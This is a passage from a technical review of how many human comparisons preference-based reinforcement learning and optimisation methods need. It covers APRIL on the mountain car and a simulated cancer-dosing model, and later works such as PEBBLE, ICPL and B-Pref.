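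A learned utility can therefore rank thousands of candidates between one question to the person and the next, and CMA-ES can use those rankings to search. Programming by Feedback combined the two on the bicycle task and needed 15 comparisons in total. CMA-ES's default population for a policy of that size is 20, so a person would need at least 62 comparisons to fully rank a single generation.

This saving depends on the estimated utility being accurate for the candidates that the search considers. A search for the highest estimated utility tends to find candidates whose utility the learner overestimates, and only another answer from the expert can reveal the mistake. When the expert judges the candidates directly, the learner's errors cannot affect which one is chosen, though the expert's own errors still can. Direct judgement also needs fewer trial runs, which can matter more than the additional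 questions on a physical robot.

### Searches built for human judges

In interactive evolution, a person does the selection step of an evolutionary algorithm, typically for images, sounds or designs that no formula can score. The person chooses the candidates they like from a small population, and the algorithm produces variations of them for the next generation. The person's fatigue limits the size of the population and the number of generations.

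In the pilot studies for *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), data scientists and engineers at Meta took 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison on average. The researchers estimate that 75 comparisons take 15 minutes. At that speed, the 900 comparisons for CMA-ES on the sum of squares would take three hours. Watching and comparing two long runs of a robot would take longer than comparing sets of outcomes on a screen, as these participants did.

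Preferential Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of questions by adding a model. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) fit a Gaussian process to an expert's judgements of "duels" between two parameter settings. The Gaussian process predicts a value and an uncertainty for every setting, assuming that similar settings have similar values. The method uses these predictions to choose the next duel, so earlier answers continue to inform the search. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that the uncertainty about both settings stays high even after a duel, because the expert never gives either setting a value.

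The model is usually a function of the parameters, so it works less well for neural networks. In the 2011 maze experiment by Akrour and colleagues, a utility fitted to network weights didn't help at all. The approach suits tasks with a few parameters that have smooth effects, such as controller gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tune such gains on a simulated mobile robot. They assume the user has an ideal setting in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Their method shows the user two settings on opposite sides of its current best estimate, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. It keeps the two settings a moderate distance apart, because people judge unreliably when options are almost identical or have little in common.

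Budgets in recent experiments also grow with the number of parameters. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares each new setting with the current winner, so N settings require N − 1 comparisons. The experiments allowed 2 + 10d settings on standard benchmarks and 15d on policy search, where d is the number of parameters. For 37 parameters, that is 372 and 555 settings. The experimenters chose these limits, so a method may find a good policy well before reaching them.

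Other researchers try to get more information from each question. In *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020), the user picks the best point along a line of settings, for instance with a slider. Each answer on a slider with 100 distinguishable positions can carry up to 6.6 bits. On a test function with two parameters, random slider questions almost immediately matched the accuracy of 2,000 random pairwise comparisons. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) likewise attributes needing far fewer rounds to letting the user choose from a continuous range.

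For visual designs, moving a slider updates the picture immediately. On the mountain car, each slider position would need a new run, and the user would have to watch enough runs to find the best position, so one answer would involve many judgements.

Offering a few fixed alternatives is easier to arrange for a robot. *qEUBO* (2023) chooses a set of options by the expected utility of the best one, which extends the idea behind APRIL's criterion from two options to several. Showing more than two options at a time gave a significant benefit in its experiments, whereas an earlier study had found little. Such experiments need fewer queries, but the person has more to look at in each.

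### Policy search from rankings

Some newer methods return to direct search without a model of the expert, but use rankings to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. This is called zeroth-order optimisation because the search has no access to derivatives. These methods make small random changes to the policy, have the expert rank the resulting runs, and move the parameters towards the changes that ranked well.

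*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) claims to present the first zeroth-order algorithm for ranking feedback with a theoretical guarantee. The method can optimise a policy when the only feedback is a ranking of episodes by total reward. The demonstration with people used a different task, ranking images generated by Stable Diffusion.

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human comparisons. The method avoids the errors that a learned reward can introduce, but it cannot test candidates without asking people, so each policy update needs new judgements, as in CMA-ES.

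*Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) divides its comparisons in a similar way. Each iteration uses a batch of comparisons to estimate a direction and one more to update the best point so far.

Noise also increases the number of comparisons needed for selection. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) based an evolutionary policy search on a "racing" algorithm, which keeps comparing candidates until it can identify the best ones with reasonable confidence. Candidates of similar quality need the most comparisons, even though confusing them does the least harm.

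### Language models that propose rewards

A search can also need few judgements because its candidates are good from the start. In *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning), Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) give a language model a description of the task and the code of the environment, and the model writes six candidate reward functions as programs. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst, and the model uses this choice to write six new reward functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

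Yu and colleagues count the choices as comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds come to 45. The final choice adds four, for a total of 49. The choices carry less information than 49 separate comparisons could. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst from six videos, so all the choices together carry at most 27 bits.

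The main experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, with a program as the expert. The baselines were PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, three preference learners that train a neural network reward model from scratch. With 49 comparisons, they failed on most tasks. Even with 15,000, they generally did worse than ICPL, except on the two simplest tasks, where all methods did equally well. Yu and colleagues estimate that ICPL needs over thirty times fewer comparisons.

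On those two simple tasks, the language model wrote a correct reward function before receiving any feedback, so its training data and the task description had already supplied what the baselines had to learn from comparisons. The count of 49 does not include the human work of writing that description. On the harder tasks, Yu and colleagues report that the rewards kept improving from round to round, which indicates that the choices also contributed.

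The comparison has other limits. Each method's score was the highest of five experiments, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt with 49 comparisons would succeed. The simulated expert made no mistakes. The language model also received automatic reports on how each component of the reward changed during training. Every attempt required 30 complete training runs, although these took less than a day on one graphics processor.

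Yu and colleagues repeated the tasks with human participants and added a task with no obvious reward formula, in which a simulated humanoid had to jump like a person. With human choices, the method produced a humanoid that bent both legs and jumped stably.

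## What did the 2012 comparison of the three methods find?

Akrour and colleagues ran APRIL, inverse reinforcement learning and CMA-ES on the mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, and averaged the results over 101 runs. On both tasks, the policy was a neural network with two inputs and one hidden layer. Its single output set the car's acceleration or the drug dose. The car's network had nine hidden units and 37 weights, and the cancer network had 99 hidden units and 397 weights. CMA-ES used its default settings.

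A program took the expert's place. On the mountain car, it judged runs by how soon the car reached the top or how close it came. On the cancer task, it preferred the run with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of treatment.

### The cancer model

The model comes from Zhao (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, who used it to test whether a learner could discover good dosing schedules from trial data. It describes an invented cancer. Each month the policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, which is how unwell the patient feels, and each of these two problems makes the other worse. If $s_k$ is the tumour size after k months, $x_k$ the toxicity and $a_k$ the dose, the equations that Akrour and colleagues print are

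$$s_{k+1} = s_k + 0.15\max(x_k, x_0) - 1.2\,(a_k-0.5)\,\mathbf{1}(s_k>0) + \varepsilon,$$
$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.1\max(s_k, s_0) + 1.2\,(a_k-0.5) + \varepsilon.$$

The factor **1**(sₖ > 0) equals 1 while there is a tumour and 0 once it is gone. The noise ε is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The patient starts with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity, and can die in any month.

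Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues used this model for preference learning in 2011, with four fixed doses and a six-month treatment. Akrour and colleagues allowed any dose between 0 and 1, extended the treatment to 12 months and added the noise.

In the first equation as printed, the factor **1**(sₖ > 0) applies only to the effect of the dose, so toxicity would make a tumour regrow after it had disappeared. In Zhao's version, the factor applies to the whole change in tumour size, so a patient whose tumour reaches zero is cured. Akrour and colleagues probably used Zhao's version, because they say that under the best treatment, tumour size and toxicity are both zero much of the time. Under the printed equation, no schedule could even bring the sum of tumour size and toxicity below its starting value of 1.3, assuming no noise and that neither quantity can fall below zero.

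In Zhao's version, the two dose terms cancel out in the sum while there is a tumour, so the sum grows by at least 0.13 a month whatever the dose. It can fall only after the tumour has gone, when the patient can stop taking the drug and recover. The best plan is therefore to give high doses until the tumour has gone and then stop. The table shows what happens to a patient who takes the stated dose for as long as there is a tumour, assuming no noise or risk of death.

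| End of month | Tumour at dose 1 | Toxicity at dose 1 | Tumour at dose 0.8 | Toxicity at dose 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.46 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.19 | 0.44 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 2.94 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 3.92 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.83 | 5.89 |

At dose 0.8, toxicity builds up until it makes the tumour grow faster than the drug can shrink it. A dose of 0.9 still works, with the tumour gone in month 4 and the toxicity gone in month 10. The simulated expert would judge that patient and the one on the full dose to be equally well treated, because both end with no tumour and no toxicity.

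### The results

| Method | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Optimal policy after 7 rounds on average | Optimal policy in the second round |
| APRIL | Matched IRL after 15 rounds | Matched IRL after 15 rounds |
| CMA-ES | Did not catch up within the budget | Far from the target without noise, and worse with it |

Akrour and colleagues attribute IRL's quick success on the cancer task to the features. These seem to have been the same automatically generated clusters of states that APRIL used, and one of them represented zero tumour and zero toxicity. The demonstration included so much time in this state that IRL gave its feature the largest weight, and the best policy for that reward was to reach the state as soon as possible. On the schedule with the full dose, the patient reaches it at the end of month 8 and stays there.

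This explanation depends on the longer treatment. The tumour cannot disappear before month 3, and even the best schedule leaves toxicity at about 0.5 after six months. In the original six-month version, a demonstration would therefore never have reached the state that made the task easy for IRL.

The mountain car had no such feature. A run stopped when the car reached the top, so the top never appeared in the description of a trajectory. A reward that made the car hurry would have needed negative weights on all the other features, so that every step lowered the total. If any of those states had a positive weight, the car could collect more reward by staying there than by finishing. Akrour and colleagues attribute the additional rounds to the lack of expert features.

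APRIL needed the same number of rounds on both tasks, although the cancer network had more than ten times as many weights. This fits the idea that the number of questions depends on how hard the expert's utility is to learn, not on the size of the policy. But the tasks also differed in their dynamics, features and the expert's rule, so two results cannot isolate the effect of network size.

The figure of fifteen is approximate. The first run has nothing to be compared with, so fifteen runs allow only fourteen comparisons unless the count starts after the first run. Akrour and colleagues mention "a couple of dozen rankings" in their abstract.

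### One demonstration against fifteen answers

Akrour and colleagues plotted all three methods against the number of trajectories shown to the expert. This is the right measure for APRIL, because the expert judges one new trajectory in each round. But IRL shows the expert no trajectories, and its seven rounds on the mountain car were rounds of computation.

The plots therefore can't show that IRL needed about half as much from the expert as APRIL on the mountain car, or less than a seventh as much on the cancer task. On both tasks, the expert gave one optimal demonstration for IRL and about fifteen one-bit answers for APRIL.

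Fifteen bits is also only an upper limit on what APRIL learned from the answers. The expert always compared the new run with the best so far, and a strong earlier run makes the answer easier to predict. If the quality of each run were random and independent, the second run would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1 in 3 and the sixteenth 1 in 16. The entropies of these fifteen answers add up to about 8.5 bits. APRIL's answers may have carried more information, because its runs were not random and its selection criterion favours runs that have a real chance of beating the best so far. The published results do not show how often the new run won.

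The demonstration is no easier to measure. On the mountain car, one run was a complete demonstration, but in the noisy versions of the cancer task, one demonstration is one patient's history, and its feature totals can differ from the expert's average. IRL succeeded anyway, probably because it only needed to learn that one state was worth reaching, which even an unusual patient's history would show.

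### CMA-ES had barely started

The result for CMA-ES is weak evidence of how many evaluations it needs. If the 2012 experiment used Hansen's default population sizes (14 for the mountain car and 21 for the cancer task) and ran each candidate once, then after 15 trajectories CMA-ES had completed one generation on the mountain car and none on the cancer task. That means 14 of the 15 mountain car policies and all 15 cancer policies would have come from the initial distribution.

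APRIL had therefore outperformed something close to random sampling. Even 42 trajectories would have allowed CMA-ES only three updates on the mountain car and two on the cancer task, while a search over 37 weights typically takes hundreds of runs on the simplest test function. Running CMA-ES until it matched IRL, and reporting how many evaluations that took, would have been more informative. The number could well have been in the thousands, which would have supported the same conclusion much more strongly.

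Noise makes a short search harder still. If each equation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 24 random changes over a year give the final sum a standard deviation of about 1, ignoring how tumour and toxicity affect each other. A difference of 1 between two patients could therefore be due to luck. CMA-ES would have needed 231 runs for its first generation to average over 11 trajectories per candidate, as APRIL did in its internal scoring.

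Akrour and colleagues also do not say what signal CMA-ES received. There are at least two possibilities, and they lead to different counts:

- The expert may have ranked the runs in each generation. A full ranking of 14 runs can carry up to 36.3 bits, so CMA-ES would have received more information per run than APRIL did.
- A program may have supplied a score, such as the number of steps to the top. With 1,000 possible values, one score can carry almost 10 bits, although CMA-ES uses only the resulting order.

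A trajectory in inverse reinforcement learning or black-box search does not represent the same amount of expert input as one of APRIL's comparisons, so the horizontal axis means something different for each of the three methods.

### How fifteen bits can be enough

Fifteen answers can separate at most 32,768 cases, far fewer than there are networks, but any satisfactory network will do. Suppose that a share q of all networks would satisfy the expert, and that the learner has no idea where they are. It picks a satisfactory one with probability q at first, and after k answers with probability at most

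$$2^k q.$$

Ten perfect answers could be enough if one network in 1,000 is satisfactory, and fifteen could be enough if one in 32,768 is. The number of weights affects how many answers are needed only by changing q.

On these tasks, q is probably not tiny, because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same policy. Reordering the nine hidden units of the mountain car network, together with their connections, doesn't change its behaviour, so a typical network has 362,880 equivalent versions. Specifying one of them takes over 18 bits, which the learner doesn't need. For the 99 hidden units of the cancer network, the order alone accounts for about 518 bits.

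Networks that behave differently can also be equally satisfactory. A treatment policy only has to give a high dose while there is a tumour and almost none afterwards. A single hidden unit can do this, so the other 98 are not needed. On the mountain car, the policy "push in the direction of motion" is just as simple.

On the other hand, q cannot be very large. If one network in ten were satisfactory, fifteen random draws would have a 79% chance of including at least one, and CMA-ES should have looked much better. The paper does not report the initial distribution of CMA-ES's candidates, so this gives only a rough idea of how rare satisfactory networks were.

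The bound $2^k q$ applies to a learner whose only information is the expert's answers. APRIL also learned from its own runs how the weights affect behaviour, so the expert's answers only had to indicate which behaviour was better. If the learner has 200 clusters of states and the expert cares about reaching one of them, identifying that cluster takes 7.6 bits.

Akrour and colleagues note that there were always few comparisons relative to the number of clusters, each of which had its own weight in the utility. Even after fifteen answers, many different sets of weights fit every answer, so most of the utility was undetermined. This did little harm because only the policy had to be good.

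The information about behaviour came from trial runs, which the experiment did not count. If APRIL considered 100 policies in each of 15 rounds on the cancer task, at 11 trajectories per policy, it would have simulated 16,500 treatments, while the expert saw about fifteen. The real number is unknown because Akrour and colleagues do not report how many candidates APRIL considered or how it searched for them. They rule out simulators for swarm robotics as too slow and inaccurate, so the robots themselves would have to perform the trial runs.

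### What the simulated experts left out

In the experiment, about fifteen consistent answers were enough to match IRL on two small tasks with two-dimensional states. A person might need to give more, because the simulated experts applied their rule without mistakes, however small the difference between two runs. In their 2013 paper on robot education, Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that having to watch whole trajectories may make a person's errors more likely.

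On the cancer task, an expert's correct answer can also mislead the learner, because the expert judges one patient's outcome while the learner has to identify which policy is better on average. If a patient does well by chance under a mediocre policy, that run can remain the best so far, beating runs from better policies. APRIL averaged over trajectories when choosing a policy, but the expert saw only one of them.

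The simulated expert's rule also refers to the patient's condition after 12 months, but Akrour and colleagues do not explain how the expert ranked a run in which the patient died earlier. This could affect many comparisons. In Zhao's model, the monthly risk of death rises with the sum of tumour size and toxicity. With the constants from a later study of the same model, even the patient on the full dose in the table would have only about a 52% chance of surviving the year.

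The task also shows how much the low count depends on having a simulator. APRIL chooses each new policy after receiving the previous answer, so fifteen comparisons with real patients would require sixteen year-long treatments, one after another. Zhao's design requires many more patients (1,000 in the simulation) but treats them in parallel and takes six months.

### A longer test of CMA-ES on the cancer model

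In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues ran CMA-ES on the cancer model for up to 10,000 simulated treatments, a larger budget than it had in 2012. They ranked the candidates using only pairwise comparisons between runs. The study was not a replication, because the treatment lasted six months, the policy had only one weight for each of the two state variables, and the constants 0.1 and 0.15 were swapped from their 2012 positions. They also did not test APRIL or IRL.

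The simulated expert also used a different rule. It preferred a patient who survived to one who died. If both survived, it preferred the run that was at least as good on both the worst toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size. If each run was better on one measure, or if both patients died, it expressed no preference.

The search kept the best three of the seven candidates in each generation. To pick them, the racing algorithm ran every candidate several times, up to a limit, and compared runs from different candidates. The limit was initially three runs per candidate, which gives 189 pairs to compare. A person who judged them all would give more than twelve times as many answers in one generation as APRIL needed in total. At the maximum of 100 runs per candidate, there are 210,000 pairs.

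After 10,000 treatments, CMA-ES had found good policies. None of the alternatives, which included fixed doses, random doses and three other learning methods, beat it on both toxicity and tumour size. CMA-ES can therefore learn this task from comparisons alone, at least with a very small policy. Its failure in 2012 was at least partly due to the limited budget, although the larger network used then would also have made the search harder.

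The 10,000 treatments exclude those used for tuning. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tried eight initial step sizes and five confidence levels, and trained 100 times with each combination. If every run used the full budget, tuning took 40 million simulated treatments. They chose the best settings by numerical reward, then used the same settings for the version that learned from comparisons. That version therefore benefited indirectly from a reward function it was meant to work without. CMA-ES ran with default settings in 2012, so it did not have this advantage.

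Many of the comparisons were uninformative because so many patients died. If 80% of patients die, the expert has no basis for a preference in at least 64% of random pairs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a lower risk of death. For a patient with a tumour size and toxicity of 1 each, the change reduced the monthly risk from 12.7% to 0.7%.

In this second experiment, the two methods that learned from comparisons achieved higher survival rates than all the others. They did no better than fixed or random doses on Zhao's numerical reward, which subtracts 60 points for a death, adds 15 for a cure and adds or subtracts 5 for large changes in tumour size or toxicity. These methods would have the lowest expert sample complexity in the study if the target were survival, but they might never reach a target based on the reward.

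## How many comparisons do harder control tasks take?

The 2012 tasks had two-dimensional states and policies with at most 397 weights, and about fifteen comparisons were enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari video games in which the learner sees only the screen. They used 700 human comparisons for each robot and 5,500 for each game. They estimated that this was about a hundred times as many comparisons as in APRIL and its successor but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs.

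### A learned reward for robots and games

APRIL scored a run with one weight per cluster of states, while Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network that gives every step a reward. They assumed the expert's answers follow the exponential noise model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, with β = 1 and each fragment's reward equal to the sum of the network's rewards for its steps.

Training adjusts the network to make the expert's answers as probable as possible. On its own, this model gives almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair, so one such mistake could badly distort the reward. The model therefore also includes a 10% chance that the expert answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

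Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the predicted rewards. To choose questions, the learner trains three reward networks on different samples of the answers and picks the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. After that, the learner asked questions at a rate proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far, so the total number of questions grew only with the logarithm of training time.

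With 700 comparisons, the learner nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated expert, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for movements that usually come before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, though each task had only one run with human answers. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human answers were clearly better, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

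Those instructions were quite specific. For the one-legged Hopper, people had to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. In their 700 answers, they were therefore applying a rule that the experimenters had already put into words. Someone with a vaguer goal might answer less consistently and need more comparisons.

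Christiano and colleagues also removed a source of information that would have made the number of comparisons look lower. In the standard versions of these tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which tells the learner something about the goal without any answer from the expert. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward that the learner had to discover. The 2012 mountain car experiment left in a similar source of information, since a run stopped when the car reached the top.

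The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the learner came close to the results of training on the game score on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. With human comparisons, the learner failed to get past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. On the driving game Enduro, human comparisons led to a better policy than the game score did, because random exploration seldom passes a car and people gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

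### Reusing the learner's own runs

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from runs of the current policy and then discard them. These work well when the reward keeps changing, but they need a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step and learns from it repeatedly.

When the reward model changes, stored steps still carry rewards from the old version. Suppose the model first gives a robot +1 for leaning forward, then −1 after more answers. The policy would then learn from contradictory rewards for the same movement. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the model changes, which takes computing time but no new runs or answers.

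PEBBLE's second addition comes before the first question. A random policy mostly twitches and falls, so pairs of its clips look much alike and an expert has little to judge. For 10,000 steps, the learner therefore rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar states,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest state among those already stored. The exploration contains no information about what the expert wants, but it supplies more varied behaviour to ask about.

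On three simulated walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. On the four-legged walker, relabelling improved results greatly, and exploration improved them further.

PrefPPO's failure with 2,100 comparisons also shows that a count means little outside its own benchmark, since 700 were nearly enough for the original method on a different set of robots. Counts for the backflip are hard to compare too. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated Hopper to do backflips with 900 human comparisons, and Lee and colleagues did so with 50, but the two teams used different environments, answered the comparisons themselves and had no common score for a backflip.

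PEBBLE used many more comparisons on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. It matched training on the true reward on all six tasks tested. Four had budgets of up to 10,000 comparisons, and the other two, Drawer Open and Sweep Into, had up to 50,000. One reason for the high counts may be that many of these tasks have stages. An expert cannot say where the arm should move a block until the arm has learned to hold one. The fragments were also only ten steps long, compared with 50 for the walking robots.

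### Answers from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, cut the Meta-World budgets by a factor of 20 by training the reward model on other tasks first. They used meta-learning, which looks for initial weights that a few updates can adapt to any task in a family. After each new batch of comparisons on a new task, the learner returns to those initial weights and fits them to all the comparisons so far. Continuing from the latest weights instead worked less well.

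The learner came close to 100% success on almost all of six new tasks, with 200 comparisons for the easiest and 2,500 for the hardest. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same reduced numbers of comparisons. On three of the tasks, half as many comparisons gave nearly the same result.

The pre-training data came from ten earlier tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled all 1.5 million comparisons using the known reward functions of those tasks. The six new tasks together used 4,900 comparisons instead of 98,000, but pre-training had used sixteen times as many as the 93,100 saved. If a person had to label the pre-training data, it would take about 97 new tasks of this kind to save as many comparisons as pre-training used. If reward functions are already written for a family of tasks, the labels take almost no effort to produce, and the person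 who teaches the next task gets the full benefit of the 20-fold reduction.

Pre-training on earlier tasks can also bias the reward towards behaviour that doesn't suit a new task. With human answers, PEBBLE could not learn to close a window but made good progress on closing a door, because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first, which made closing the door harder than necessary. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning a reward from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

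They also moved policies from simulation to a real arm. With 200 comparisons, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, but success required it to stop within 2.5 centimetres. In a block-pushing task with 2,000 comparisons, the block ended about 19 centimetres from one target and 6 from another, and success required it to be within 5. PEBBLE was further off each time. These distances partly reflect errors from the move to a real arm, so they don't measure the quality of the learned reward alone.

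### Learning how the environment responds

Reward models can also learn from unlabeled data. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) train part of the reward network to predict what happens after each action, using every step the policy has taken. A single linear layer then converts the network's internal description of an action into a reward. If two different joint movements both make a robot stumble, their descriptions should be similar, so an answer about one also informs the learner about the other. The learner then needs fewer answers, because it learns from its own runs which movements have the same effect.

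The method, REED, has two versions that train the prediction differently. The table compares them with PEBBLE and two extensions of it, SURF and MRN. SURF generates extra training labels from the model's own confident predictions, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy performs. A score of 1 means performance equal to training on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | MRN |
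|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
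| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

These scores are averages over all of training, so a low score can mean slow learning, a poor final policy or both. A policy that was useless for the first half of training and perfect for the second would get 0.5.

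Metcalf and colleagues summarise their result as a tenfold reduction in comparisons on the three walking and running tasks, from 500 to 50. The averages support this for the quadruped, where REED with 50 comparisons beats PEBBLE with 500. On the other two tasks, REED comes reasonably close but scores lower. They also report 83% for REED on the quadruped in their abstract, but the table lists 0.65 for REED and 0.83 for MRN, so one of the two is probably wrong. On the Meta-World tasks, one version of REED failed completely and the other was about level with SURF.

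### What the counts have in common, and what they don't

The table below lists comparison budgets from the PEBBLE and few-shot experiments. The number of environment steps follows from the interval between feedback sessions and the number of comparisons per session. It covers only the steps up to the last comparison. Training continued after that, so the total was higher.

| Task and method | Comparisons | Steps per fragment | Steps until the last question | Result against training on the true reward |
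|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, Cheetah-run; PEBBLE | 1,400 | 50 | about 200,000 | Equal return |
| Quadruped-walk; PEBBLE | 1,400 | 50 | about 400,000 | Equal return |
| Button Press; PEBBLE | up to 10,000 | 10 | about 375,000 | Equal success rate |
| Sweep Into; PEBBLE | up to 50,000 | 10 | about 1.9 million | Equal success rate |
| Window Close; few-shot | 200 | 25 | about 125,000 | Equal success rate |
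| Button Press; few-shot | 500 | 25 | about 310,000 | Lower success rate |
| Sweep Into; few-shot | 2,500 | 25 | about 625,000 | Equal success rate |

Because fragment lengths differ, the reduction in the expert's work depends on whether it is measured in answers given or steps watched. On Sweep Into, PEBBLE's published budget is 50,000 pairs of ten-step fragments, or a million steps to watch. A budget of 2,500 pairs of 25-step fragments requires a twentieth of the answers but an eighth of the watching, or 125,000 steps.

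On Meta-World, the score is the share of attempts that complete the task, but the simulated expert compares fragments by a detailed reward that also counts partial progress, such as moving the arm closer to an object. An expert who looked only for completion would see two failures in most early pairs, so learning would take more questions.

Even tasks with the same name can differ in whether the learner sees the target position. Hejna and Sadigh hid it, so the learner had to infer it from comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) follows a newer convention in which the target position changes from run to run but the learner can see it. The comparisons then don't have to convey where the target is, so the number of comparisons used in one version is a poor guide to the number needed in the other.

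*PAWS* also reports results for an older method, DPPO, which suggest that more comparisons don't always help. DPPO's average success rate on ten Meta-World tasks was 12.7% in a column labelled 50 and 13.7% in one labelled 500, apparently the number of comparisons. If so, ten times as many comparisons raised the success rate by one percentage point, and something other than a shortage of comparisons must have been limiting the method.

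*OPRIDE* (2026) learns from recorded runs, so the policy needs no environment steps beyond those used to make the recordings. Its Meta-World scores range from 14 on an assembly task to 93 on picking objects from a bin. It beat four other methods on most of the tasks, but on basketball it scored 61 and one of the others scored 83. Because scores vary so much within one benchmark, an average over a few tasks depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

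*SENIOR* (2025) selects questions and also steers exploration between them, and can be added to PEBBLE or MRN. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has the expert give a reason with each preference. The learner received 2,000 such answers on each of three Meta-World tasks, then transferred the learned reward to a fourth task without further questions. Because each reason adds information to the preference, the 6,000 answers can carry more than 6,000 bits. The fourth task required no new answers, but it relied on those given for the first three.

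### Experts who err, skip or forget

Nearly all of these counts come from programs that always prefer the fragment with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to find out how far the results depend on that. It has two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, and six simulated experts:

| Expert | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher total reward |
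| Stochastic | Follows the exponential noise model, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |
| Skip | Refuses to judge if both fragments are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |

For the skipping and tying experts, the threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a fragment of that length. If a policy earns 400 over 1,000 steps, it earns 20 in 50 steps, and the threshold is 2. The threshold therefore rises as the policy improves. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for unreliable answers, uses the same rule for ties.

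The myopic expert puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step fragment. This should matter little for steady walking, where the end of a fragment looks much like the beginning, and more for a task in which the arm does something decisive early on.

PEBBLE and PrefPPO both performed well with experts who could skip questions or declare ties. On the quadruped, the hardest of the walking tasks, these experts were more useful than the oracle. An expert who can declare a tie has three possible answers, so each answer can carry up to 1.58 bits instead of one. The oracle must pick a winner even when the difference is negligible, and the learner then treats the choice as if it mattered.

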